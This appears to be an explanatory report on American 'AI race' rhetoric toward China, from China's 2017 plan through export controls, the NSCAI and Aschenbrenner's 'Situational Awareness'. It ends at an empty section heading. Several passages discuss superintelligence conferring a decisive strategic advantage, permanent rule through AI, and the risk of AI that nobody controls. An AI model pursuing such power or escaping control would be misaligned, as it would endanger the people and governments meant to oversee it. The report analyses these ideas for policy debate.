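# "Winning the AI race" against China: what American officials and AI executives say, and the values and fears they invoke

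## What a call to win the AI race claims

The "AI race" is a common name for the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. American officials and technology executives have invoked it since 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in the field. They usually do so to argue for a policy, such as research funding, limits on what China may buy, or lighter regulation at home. In this report, a "race appeal" is a public statement that uses the danger of China leading in AI as a reason for some American policy. Many race appeals also include the "free-society justification", the moral claim that America must lead because an authoritarian state's lead would endanger liberty.

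### Two AI industries and a few terms

Private companies build the leading models in both countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known American developers. The Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which work under the rules of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), China's ruling party. In its 2026 AI Index, a yearly statistical survey, Stanford University counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The United States also hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, as MeriTalk (2026) reported from the same survey. Yet Stanford found the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and China leads in patents, publications and industrial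 robots, as Fortune (2026) noted. These numbers don't settle who is ahead, because private investment leaves out state money and the 2.7 percent is based on scores from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. Such votes don't reliably show which country's models would be more useful to a weapons designer.

Frontier AI means the most capable models that exist at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though speakers draw the line in different places. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Rendall (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), requires this only on most tasks. So two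 people who call for a "race to AGI" may mean different levels of capability. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The 2026 paper suggests it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

Compute means the advanced chips, and the processing they provide, that developers need to train and run AI models. Governments care about compute because they can control it. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains in *AI and Policy, Both Foreign and Domestic* (2026) that chips, data centers and power supplies are physical, whereas data and algorithms move easily. Export controls are American and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Washington has both tightened and loosened them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would let the chip designer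 Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Babic and Wong (2026) open with that decision in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, which argues that "AI race" is a misnomer.

### Five steps

Written out in full, a race appeal runs like this:

1. The United States and China are in a race for AI.
2. Somebody can win it.
3. China could be the winner.
4. A Chinese victory would be ruinous.
5. Therefore America should adopt policy X.

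Speakers seldom state all five, and a listener who accepts one of them has not thereby accepted the next.

Two countries can race without either being able to win. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI has no finish line and that leads in it do not last. Their best example is OpenAI's o1, the company's first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades. The o1 example also involves a product on public sale, so it is weak evidence about a developer that keeps its best model to itself.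 The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) takes the opposite view in a July 2026 paper, which calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China.

Even if the race can be won, China may not be in it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and describes the race to AGI as mostly between American companies. Rendall and his co-authors agree that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This is a good reply to claims that China is sprinting, but a weaker one to the claim that China could come out ahead, since a country can overtake a rival without trying to race it.

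Whether losing the AI race to China would be ruinous depends on what the winner gains. Losing would be as bad as the speakers fear if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate every rival and keep doing so. If China only gained a bigger share of the software market, America would lose sales. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that without a decisive strategic advantage, the winner cannot dominate everyone else, and the others may catch up in time.

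Appeals most often fail at the last step, because the same alarm supports opposite policies. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in May 2025, concluded that America should not impose European-style regulation on its AI developers. *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* (Shen and Kessler 2024), written for Third Way, a center-left think tank in Washington, took the rivalry just as seriously and concluded that Congress should pass guardrails for AI and make it easier for foreign talent to immigrate. Policy X has to meet two conditions: it must make a Chinese victory less likely, and it must not do more harm than it prevents. Rendall and colleagues think racing fails the second, since it could lead to war, or to AI that nobody controls, whichever country was ahead.

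A race appeal can succeed even if its factual steps are uncertain. If a listener gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. That may be enough to justify X, since people insure their houses against much less likely fires. But insurance has to be worth its premium, so the listener also needs to know how far X would lower the chance of a Chinese victory and what its downsides would be. A speaker who talks only about how terrible losing would be leaves out both.

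### Seven values and six fears

Speakers differ most over what a Chinese victory would destroy. The values they invoke come down to seven:

- Political liberty and human rights: people can choose and remove their rulers, and the state may not abuse them.
- Free speech: people can say, publish and read things the government dislikes.
- Privacy: people have a say in who collects information about them.
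- Rule of law: known rules and independent courts bind the government too.
- Prosperity: growth, jobs, cures and whatever else AI may bring.
- National or Western leadership: America, alone or with its allies, sets the terms that others follow.
- Safety: AI systems do what people intend and do not cause disasters.

And the fears to six:

- Military defeat: AI gives China's forces an edge that American forces cannot match.
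- Automated repression: a state uses AI to watch, sort and punish people on a scale no police force could manage by hand.
- A lead that can never be recovered: whoever falls behind stays behind for good.
- Economic dependence: countries come to rely on Chinese AI, and Beijing uses their reliance as pressure.
- Spread of censorship and propaganda: Chinese models carry the CCP's version of events to users abroad.
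- Carelessly built Chinese systems: Chinese developers release powerful AI without proper safeguards, and everyone bears the accidents.

Shen and Kessler name most of the values, and they are unusual in admitting that the values have drawbacks. Americans' attachment to privacy limits the data their companies can gather, while the Chinese state collects it freely. But Chinese officials want their chatbots to reflect "the core values of socialism", and Shen and Kessler expect that sort of control to hold back innovation. They also touch on both economic dependence and automated repression when they point out that more than 140 cities run on Chinese surveillance technology.

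The free-society justification needs more evidence than an appeal to national interest does. Any country has a selfish reason not to want a rival to dominate it, whether or not the rival is democratic. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that to show an American victory would be better for the world, a speaker must also show that a liberal democracy with overwhelming power would be much less likely to abuse it. Facts about Beijing cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how Washington would behave.

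### A worked example: Andreessen's essay of 2023

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. Most of the essay argues against other people's worries about AI. He says AI will not kill us, wreck society, take all the jobs or make inequality crippling, and that existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with the criminals it helps. He then writes that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the United States and the West do not. He says the CCP views AI as a means of "authoritarian population control, full stop", and intends to spread it wherever it runs 5G networks, lends money under its Belt and Road program or supplies apps such as TikTok. His remedy is the strategy he credits to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War. He says America should "lean into AI as hard as we possibly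 can" and ignore the panics. Fortune (2023) reported that his plan ended with a call to drive American and Western AI "to absolute global dominance" and the words "We win, they lose."

Andreessen asserts that there is a race but doesn't explain what winning it would consist in or why the win would last. The rest of his essay makes a lasting win harder to explain. A few paragraphs earlier, where he argues that nobody could ban AI, he describes it as "math and code", the easiest material in the world to obtain, and says it will be everywhere, like air. If that is right, neither country can keep it from the other. On the most charitable reading, he means by dominance that a country supplies the systems the world runs on, which fits his talk of networks, loans and apps. He then needs the further premise that countries which buy Chinese technology also come under Chinese political control. Dung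 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the essay as an instance of the fear that an authoritarian state will use AGI to achieve lasting world domination, but Andreessen's claim is weaker than that.

He gives no evidence that China could win. In May 2023, the month before he published, the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. The premise that China could win was weak at the time, though it is much stronger now.

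Andreessen's "full stop" overstates a partly correct claim about what the CCP wants. Shen and Kessler describe the same surveillance and exports, but also a government that wants growth from AI and worries that the technology could weaken its control. Andreessen's case for racing also needs two more premises: that rules against the other risks would slow America enough to matter, and that speed itself is safe. He does argue for the second, saying that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. His case therefore depends on dismissing the danger that people could lose control of AI, and a reader who takes that danger seriously can't accept his conclusion about China without further argument.

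Andreessen's passage on China names Western leadership and prosperity directly, and invokes political liberty through phrases like "our way of life". The essay also defends free speech, but against American activists and officials who want to restrict what AI may say. He states outright the fear that China will export automated repression, and he implies a fear of economic dependence. The passage doesn't mention military defeat or carelessly built Chinese systems, or argue that a lost lead could never be recovered. Three years later his firm, a16z, spelled out a fear he had only hinted at. Its *Ben Horowitz* (2026), which promotes a case for open-source AI by Andreessen's business partner, warns that the values inside Chinese models will shape "how billions of devices interpret everything from Tiananmen Square to free speech".

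Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he says so with pride. He divides advocates of regulation into "Baptists", who are sincere, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit. By that test, he has a bootlegger's interest in the opposite policy. But he also says that questioning people's motives is not enough and that arguments deserve an answer on their merits, which applies to his own arguments too.

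### Race, arms race or competition

Within a few paragraphs, Andreessen speaks of a race, dominance and a Cold War, which are different things. A sporting race ends when someone crosses the finish line. The space race also had a finish line, on the Moon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that without some such end state the word "race" does not fit, just as "there is no GDP race". Those who want America to race to AGI have a finish line too, if AGI would confer a decisive strategic advantage.

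Scholars can test whether a rivalry is an arms race, even if it has no finish line. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defense analyst Paul Scharre, uses a 1979 definition in which two or more rival states raise their military spending at abnormal rates because of each other. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 percent and can reach 25. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition" over which military can learn to use the technology. Private spending on AI is enormous, but most of it does not go into weapons, so the rivalry still does not meet the definition of an arms race.

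Competition between companies is open-ended. Leads come and go, and success is usually measured by revenue and market share. CEPA, a Washington think tank, proposes using the same measures for nations. It warns that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement on which matter, that a careful selection can support any story about who is winning.

Whether a speaker calls AI a competition or a race affects which policies sound reasonable. In an open-ended competition, a government can weigh a safety rule's benefits against its drawbacks, as it does for cars or medicines, but in a race with a finish line, any delay might lose everything. Andreessen said his conversations about AI policy in Washington "go very differently" once somebody brings up China (Mollman 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). *Mutually Assured Deregulation*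 (2025) treats the arms-race story as a political tool because it restrains regulation at home and leaves international initiatives with little but statements of principle.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning that the word "race" implies. A country scores 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). So both countries race and score 2, when they could have scored 3 by both holding back. The two authors reject these scores. They argue that racing makes disasters more likely for the country that races too, and that one side's decision to race helps cause the other side to race.

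International relations scholars call that last mechanism a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Arbel and Tokson say that race talk itself creates the dilemma. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) more cautiously treated the rhetoric as a risk in its own right, but granted that it reflected real changes in what companies and governments were doing. A writer at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that whether to call it a race depends on whether one thinks the United States and China are in an existential struggle. Someone who thinks they are has a reason to prefer the word, but still has to show that the struggle exists.

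Scharre rejects the idea of an AI arms race, but he worries that belief in one could lead armed forces to field AI before they have tested it. He cites the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors, as an example of the harm haste can do. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition caused an Osprey to crash, killing 19 service members. The program manager attributed the rush to a funding deadline, and competition with a foreign rival played no part.

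## 2017 to 2021: fear of China's AI plan and the first appeals to democratic values

On July 20, 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Over the next four years, American executives and officials cited China's ambitions when they asked for research money, easier immigration for scientists, lighter rules, and closer ties between technology firms and the military. At first they spoke mostly of economic and military strength. The claim that democracy was at stake came later, and a federal commission had adopted it by 2021.

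### What the State Council planned

The plan set three deadlines. Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, "some technologies and applications" were to lead the world by 2025, and China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The quotations come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which a team of China specialists published twelve days after the plan came out. The plan also set a target size for the core AI industry at each deadline: 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (roughly $150 billion) in 2030.

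China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan said the country had to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI because developed countries already treated it as a strategic technology. The plan presented AI as a new source of economic growth, a way to improve medical care and pensions for an aging population, and a tool for national defense and what it called social governance. It said AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help keep society stable. But it also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

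The plan gave Americans good reason to fear automated repression and a stronger Chinese military, but it was much weaker evidence that China meant to dominate other countries. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) analyzed the plan in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, having just translated it. Rogier Creemers wrote that it lacked the single clear goal of a moonshot and was closer to a letter to Santa, with little about how to get the presents except by spending money. He thought it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, because Chinese officials were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as health costs and city traffic. His co-author Elsa Kania was more worried. She thought China might overtake the United States and noted that the Chinese authorities were already using face recognition to track down dissidents.

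### How Americans read the plan

American journalists were sometimes less restrained. Axios titled a 2017 article *China declares AI war with U.S*. The article traced China's ambitions to the board game Go, at which Google's AlphaGo program had beaten a South Korean master and then China's Ke Jie, the world's top player. The Chinese authorities had blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat. Axios, following the New York Times, called AlphaGo's wins China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked Americans into founding NASA.

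In November 2017 Eric Schmidt used the same comparison for the United States. He was then chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and led the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. In *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (Schmidt, 2017), he told a conference on AI and security that he had read the Chinese plan and found it simple. By his summary, China would catch up by 2020, "be better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.

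He got the first deadline right and overstated the other two. The State Council hoped to lead only in some technologies by 2025. Its goal for 2030 was to be the main center of AI innovation, which a country can be without dominating the industry. Three weeks later the defense analyst Gregory Allen made a similar mistake in CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017). He wrote that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025, five years before the plan's date. Allen was responding to people in the military and Silicon Valley who had scoffed at the plan, and he was right that they should take it seriously.

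Schmidt asked for a national AI strategy, more federal money for basic research and visas for talented foreigners. He named Iranian computer scientists in particular and said he wanted them working for Google. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reported that he disliked the term "arms race", partly because AI is not a weapon. He wanted America to do more of what it was already good at rather than copy Chinese policies.

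His argument holds even though he misread the plan. He pointed out that the interstate highways were worth building whether or not the army ever needed them to move missiles, and better research funding could likewise be worthwhile even if China never caught up. But he also said he did not care whether fear or leadership got Americans to act, which is a risky attitude for someone asking the public to trust his account of a rival.

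### From a sales pitch to a moral cause

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly made a bolder claim in private the same year. He told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", named after the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The story comes from a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, summarized in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program, and one official concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. This account should be treated with some caution because it surfaced nine years after the meetings. But nothing in the State Council's plan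 would have supported Altman's claim. The plan was a public document about industry, health care and policing as well as defense, and it spread the work over ministries, provinces and private companies.

Mark Zuckerberg invoked Chinese competition when he testified before the U.S. Senate on April 10, 2018, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained Facebook users' data without their knowledge. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help and which would not. Zuckerberg answered that companies should explain simply how they use data, users should control what they share, and the law should leave room for innovation. He gave face recognition as an example of the last point. According to the Senate transcript, he said companies should get special consent for it, but Americans must still be free to innovate, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese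 competitors".

Transformer presents this as an attempt to head off regulation. The transcript supports a slightly more favorable reading, since Zuckerberg accepted a consent rule in the same sentence. Press photographers captured a page of his prepared notes, which went further. According to Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points*, he was ready to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

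Zuckerberg did not say how much a consent rule would slow companies down, and the technology he chose was an awkward example. Quartz observed that Chinese firms owed much of their success to a government that openly used their products for public surveillance. If that is why they were ahead, a free society has a reason not to match them. Zuckerberg was in effect using China's weaker protections as an argument for limiting America's, which is nearly the opposite of arguing that America should win because it is a free society.

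The Trump administration brought values into the discussion of AI. In 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis sent the president a memo urging a national AI strategy, arguing that the United States was not keeping pace with China's plans. The Pentagon's own strategy that year warned that rivals were trying to shape AI according to their "interests, values, and societal models". In February 2019 Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI that introduced the idea of AI with "American values". *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022), which recounts this history, calls those values nebulous.

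On November 5, 2019, Mattis's successor, Mark Esper, warned a conference of officials, executives and academics that whoever harnessed AI first would have a "decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years" (*Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). He said China was building a surveillance state to censor speech and deny basic rights, and cited its repression of more than a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang. America, he said, would by contrast offer AI that protected "our fundamental belief in liberty and human rights".

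He wanted Congress to pass proper budgets on time instead of stopgap ones, and technology firms with qualms about military work to overcome them. He argued that armed forces would use AI whatever those firms did, so what mattered was whether authoritarian governments would dominate it.

This was the full free-society justification, and its factual claims were strong. Nine months earlier Allen had published CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), based on four trips to China in 2018. He quoted a general of the Chinese armed police who boasted of using face recognition and a database of "all terrorists" in Xinjiang. Esper used some of the same material, including the cheap long-range unmanned submarines and a passage from a speech by Xi Jinping, but left out Allen's finding that Chinese officials and scholars were themselves worried about an AI arms race.

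Esper's argument was weaker when he compared AI to the space race and said that whoever got there first would dominate. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, as he acknowledged, yet by his own account America came out on top. His other example was the Gulf War of 1991, when American smart bombs and stealth aircraft made Soviet equipment obsolete. He said rivals had been catching up ever since, and that by 2014 Russian drones and artillery could devastate a Ukrainian force in minutes. So a military lead may last for decades and is worth having, but it isn't permanent.

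Esper's evidence that America would behave better was a set of ethical principles that the Defense Innovation Board had proposed the week before. These were only promises and had not yet constrained anyone, but Esper had accepted that a country that appeals to liberty takes on obligations of its own.

By 2020 the appeal was a common way to ask for money. Representative Will Hurd, a Texas Republican working on a national AI strategy, said of China's pursuit of data that "they don't care about civil liberties". Fortune (2020) wrote that Schmidt and the politicians appeared to be stoking fears of Chinese dominance to create urgency about funding. Advocates wanted the government to spend $25 billion a year on AI research by 2025, while the White House planned to reach $2 billion by 2022, not counting military research.

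### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) hosted Esper in 2019. Congress had created the commission the year before to advise it and the president, and Schmidt chaired it. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked the fifteen commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). They included Safra Catz, the head of Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who was about to take over Amazon. VentureBeat also named Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud, who abstained from the final report's chapters on the foundations of future defense and on speeding up AI innovation at home because of perceived conflicts of interest.

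The conflicts of interest were hard to avoid because Congress wanted people who understood the technology, and most of them worked for companies that could sell it to the Pentagon. Schmidt still owned a large stake in Alphabet. These conflicts don't make the commission's findings wrong, but its estimates of how much the government should buy deserve more scrutiny than its description of China.

The commissioners approved their 756-page report in March 2021. "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", they wrote in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*. They thought China had the talent and ambition to overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. Their warning has proved fairly accurate so far. Halfway through the decade, Stanford's AI Index ranked the best Chinese model only slightly behind the best American one.

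They asked for billions of dollars. Transformer lists their requests: more federal money for AI research, a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request a little more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

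The commission cited democratic values both as a reason to spend on AI and as a limit on what American agencies could do. Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* quotes its argument that the government had to invest in AI to "safeguard the future of democracy". NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) has a chapter on upholding democratic values that covers privacy and civil liberties, and the final recommendations include presenting a democratic model of AI use for national security. In a statement that Datanami reprinted, Schmidt said America would need democratic allies and had to keep democratic values "at the forefront of our decisions on using AI".

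This is a better argument than Zuckerberg's. If the point of winning is to protect free societies, surveillance without safeguards defeats the purpose and gives allies who value privacy less reason to join in. Critics can also hold a government that invokes civil liberties against China to the same standard at home. But the commission put privacy in its chapters on defending America and kept it out of the half of the report about winning the technology competition, so it left open what should happen when a safeguard slows development.

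### Whether talk of a race is itself dangerous

In 2018, before most of these appeals, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both an AI race and talk of one could be dangerous. An actual race could tempt developers to cut corners on safety, and could end in conflict. Talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because people who believe they are in a race have less patience for deliberating about risks and are less willing to work with the other side. Such talk can also start a real race by setting off a security dilemma. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI as a shared project for the common good.

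Altman's reported pitch shows how this could happen. If the officials had believed him and paid for an American crash program to build AGI, China would have had a real program to respond to, even though its own had never existed. China would also have learned of the American program quickly, since Allen reports that Chinese government organizations routinely translate and analyze American government and think tank reports.

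Keeping quiet about a real competitor is also risky. The NSCAI's chairs warned in their letter that by the time a government knows most about a threat, it can often do least about it. Those who scoffed in 2017 would have given poor advice, since Allen found that a year later Chinese leaders believed they had already reached the top tier in AI, two years ahead of schedule. Race talk also came from China, where a major Tsinghua University report described "a race of 'two giants'" with the United States. A senior Chinese general said openly that the military wanted to use AI to narrow its gap with the most advanced powers.

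Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that national competition was growing and did not ask anyone to keep quiet about it. They objected to a way of describing it. Allen's 2019 study warns about China without exaggerating. He described its exports of armed drones and surveillance systems, and he mocked its proposal at the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons, which defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. He also reported that Chinese officials feared AI would make it easier to start a war by accident, and that the country still depended on foreign chips and software. Jeffrey Ding reached a similarly mixed verdict in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He judged Chinese algorithms to be of high quality but short on fundamental innovation, and Chinese hardware to be still catching up. Both studies give America reasons to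 invest in research, but neither suggests that it had eight years to avert Chinese rule.

### Counting the language of competition

Hine and Floridi tried to measure how common race talk was by comparing sixteen American policy documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden years with four national Chinese ones and a collection of provincial and city plans. They picked out each document's characteristic words with tf-idf, a standard score that rises the more often a word occurs in a document and falls the more of the other documents use it. They also used software to rate the documents' emotional tone, and counted how often each country's documents mentioned the other country.

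The NSCAI's full report names China 205 times, or about once every 1,200 words, and its executive summary does so about once every 530 words. Only one of the national Chinese documents, a paper on technical standards, mentions America. It does so eight times, usually alongside Europe or Japan or when discussing an American standards agency. The Chinese documents are mostly upbeat and about development and innovation, while the American ones contain more emotional language.

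Hine and Floridi conclude that a competitive attitude toward China underlies the American documents. They are right about how the two governments talk in public, but their counts are weaker evidence of how the governments behave. The State Council did not need to name America in 2017 when it wrote of "international competition" and the "world's major developed countries". They also compare a security commission's report with industrial plans, and any country's security officials talk more about rivals than its industrial planners do. The ratings of tone are weaker evidence still, because software may not score Chinese official prose and American English on the same scale.

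Hine and Floridi compared the local plans with a 2017 national action plan and found more than 400 closely matching passages. Guangzhou and Hubei had copied an entire section on building new industries. Hine and Floridi wonder whether local officials were committed to the national vision or were only complying to show loyalty, a question that bears on the idea of China as a single-minded competitor.

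In 2020, Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, studied more than 4,000 English-language press articles from a seven-year period. The number that framed AI as a competition was growing, but their share of all articles about AI was falling because total coverage of AI was growing faster.

In *RheFrameDetect*, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) used articles from CSET to build software that automatically finds language describing AI as a competition. To train it, they hired annotators to read about 19,000 articles from 2012 to 2019, drawn from Reuters, Defense One, Foreign Affairs and the LexisNexis news database. The annotators marked whether each article mentioned AI, whether it described AI as a competition, and in which paragraphs and words. Of the 14,072 articles that mentioned AI, 942 (6.7 percent) contained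 competition language. The share was 8 percent in Defense One, which covers the military, and 7.1 percent at Reuters.

Two annotators independently read a tenth of the articles and agreed on 97 percent of them. Because only one article in fifteen contains competition language, two people marking articles at random at that rate would both nearly always answer no, and would still agree about seven times in eight. The annotators did better than that, so the count of articles is fairly trustworthy. They agreed on only 87 percent of single paragraphs, which is about what chance would give if the figure is a simple percentage, so the count of paragraphs is not trustworthy.

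Even the 6.7 percent figure overstates talk about racing China, because it includes rivalry between companies, such as a Chinese speech recognition firm beating Facebook in a contest. But a single mention of AI was enough for an article to count as being about AI, which lowers the percentage. Even allowing for both problems, Schmidt and Esper talked about AI differently from how newspapers usually did before 2020.

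## 2022 to 2024: the claim that whoever builds powerful AI first wins for good

In 2019 Mark Esper said that the country that harnessed AI first would have an advantage on the battlefield for many years. By 2024 some influential people in American AI were making a stronger claim, that the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI might stay ahead for good. They believed that AGI was only a few years away, that progress would become very fast once AI could do the work of AI researchers and would soon lead to superintelligence, and that whoever had superintelligence first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a reader's outline of the best-known version of the argument, dates AGI to about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI to about a year later.

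Only someone who holds all three beliefs has reason to treat a few months' delay as a matter of national survival. If AGI is forty years off, a few months hardly matter, and if progress is gradual, a rival can catch up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how sudden progress might produce a decisive strategic advantage, though he was not urging America to race. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats the "superiority" and "advantage" that American writers called for ten years later as other names for this decisive strategic advantage.

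### The Biden administration and the chips

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or American equipment for making them, without a license. The department said China was using such chips to build advanced weapons, improve its military planning and abuse human rights. It did not mention AGI. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

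The Commerce Department's reasons for withholding the chips don't depend on a belief in superintelligence. If China's army and police use the chips, that is a reason to withhold them, and even a temporary delay is useful. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead is harder to defend on those grounds alone, because a government that expects steady progress can work out how large a lead it needs. It has reason to want the largest possible lead if it thinks small leads will grow, or if it can't tell how large a lead will be enough.

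Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China, and the department restricted those too in October 2023. A year later Biden signed a national security memorandum that told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster and help protect American developers from spies. An accompanying framework forbade some uses of AI, such as taking humans out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control such decisions. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the administration announced caps on how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Sullivan warned in an interview that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. Rendall and colleagues cite the interview as an example of the race narrative.

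Biden made the free-society argument in his farewell address of January 15, 2025, saying that as the land of liberty, "America — not China — must lead the world in the development of AI". He also warned that AI without safeguards could threaten Americans' own rights and privacy, so he did not treat leadership and regulation as opposites. He did not say that a lead would be permanent, a claim that came mostly from people who had worked at AI companies.

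### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superintelligence, until the company fired him in April 2024. He says he had only asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then founded an investment fund for AGI and launched it in June alongside a 165-page essay, "Situational Awareness". The fund gave him a financial stake in people believing the essay's forecast.

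Leopold Aschenbrenner makes his case about China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, or at least ten years' worth each year. A country two years ahead would then have a lead of at least twenty years at today's pace. He estimates that the American-led coalition had roughly that lead over Iraq in 1991, when it lost 292 people and 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He adds that a lead of "mere months" might be enough. At ten times the normal pace, though, a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. Turning it into twenty years would require eighty times the normal pace.

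Aschenbrenner thinks China could win. He argues that it can make adequate AI chips at two to three times the American cost, and that in a decade it has added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He says it can also steal the algorithms, because security at American labs is so poor. But he repeatedly writes "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", implying that it had not yet done so in 2024. *Against Aschenbrenner* repeats Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection that talk of a race can start one. Aschenbrenner would answer that advances in AI will alarm Beijing whatever anyone writes.

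His version of the free-society justification is unusually good. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could use robot police and near-perfect lie detectors to end all risk of revolt and rule forever. He defends democracy without relying on American virtue, saying he believes in it "because I don't know what the right values are" and wants societies to keep the ability to find and correct their mistakes. This is a reason to stop anyone, including a victorious America, from permanently imposing one set of values. He admits that whoever has such power will be strongly tempted to use it.

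He wants America to lock down its labs, build its data centers at home and put AI to military use. In *IV. The Project* he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led effort with trillions of dollars from Congress. He calls this mainly a prediction, but also "the only sane" option. He also gives safety as a reason to lead, because a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could stop for six months if its AI looked untrustworthy and still keep its lead.

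### Altman's choice between two futures

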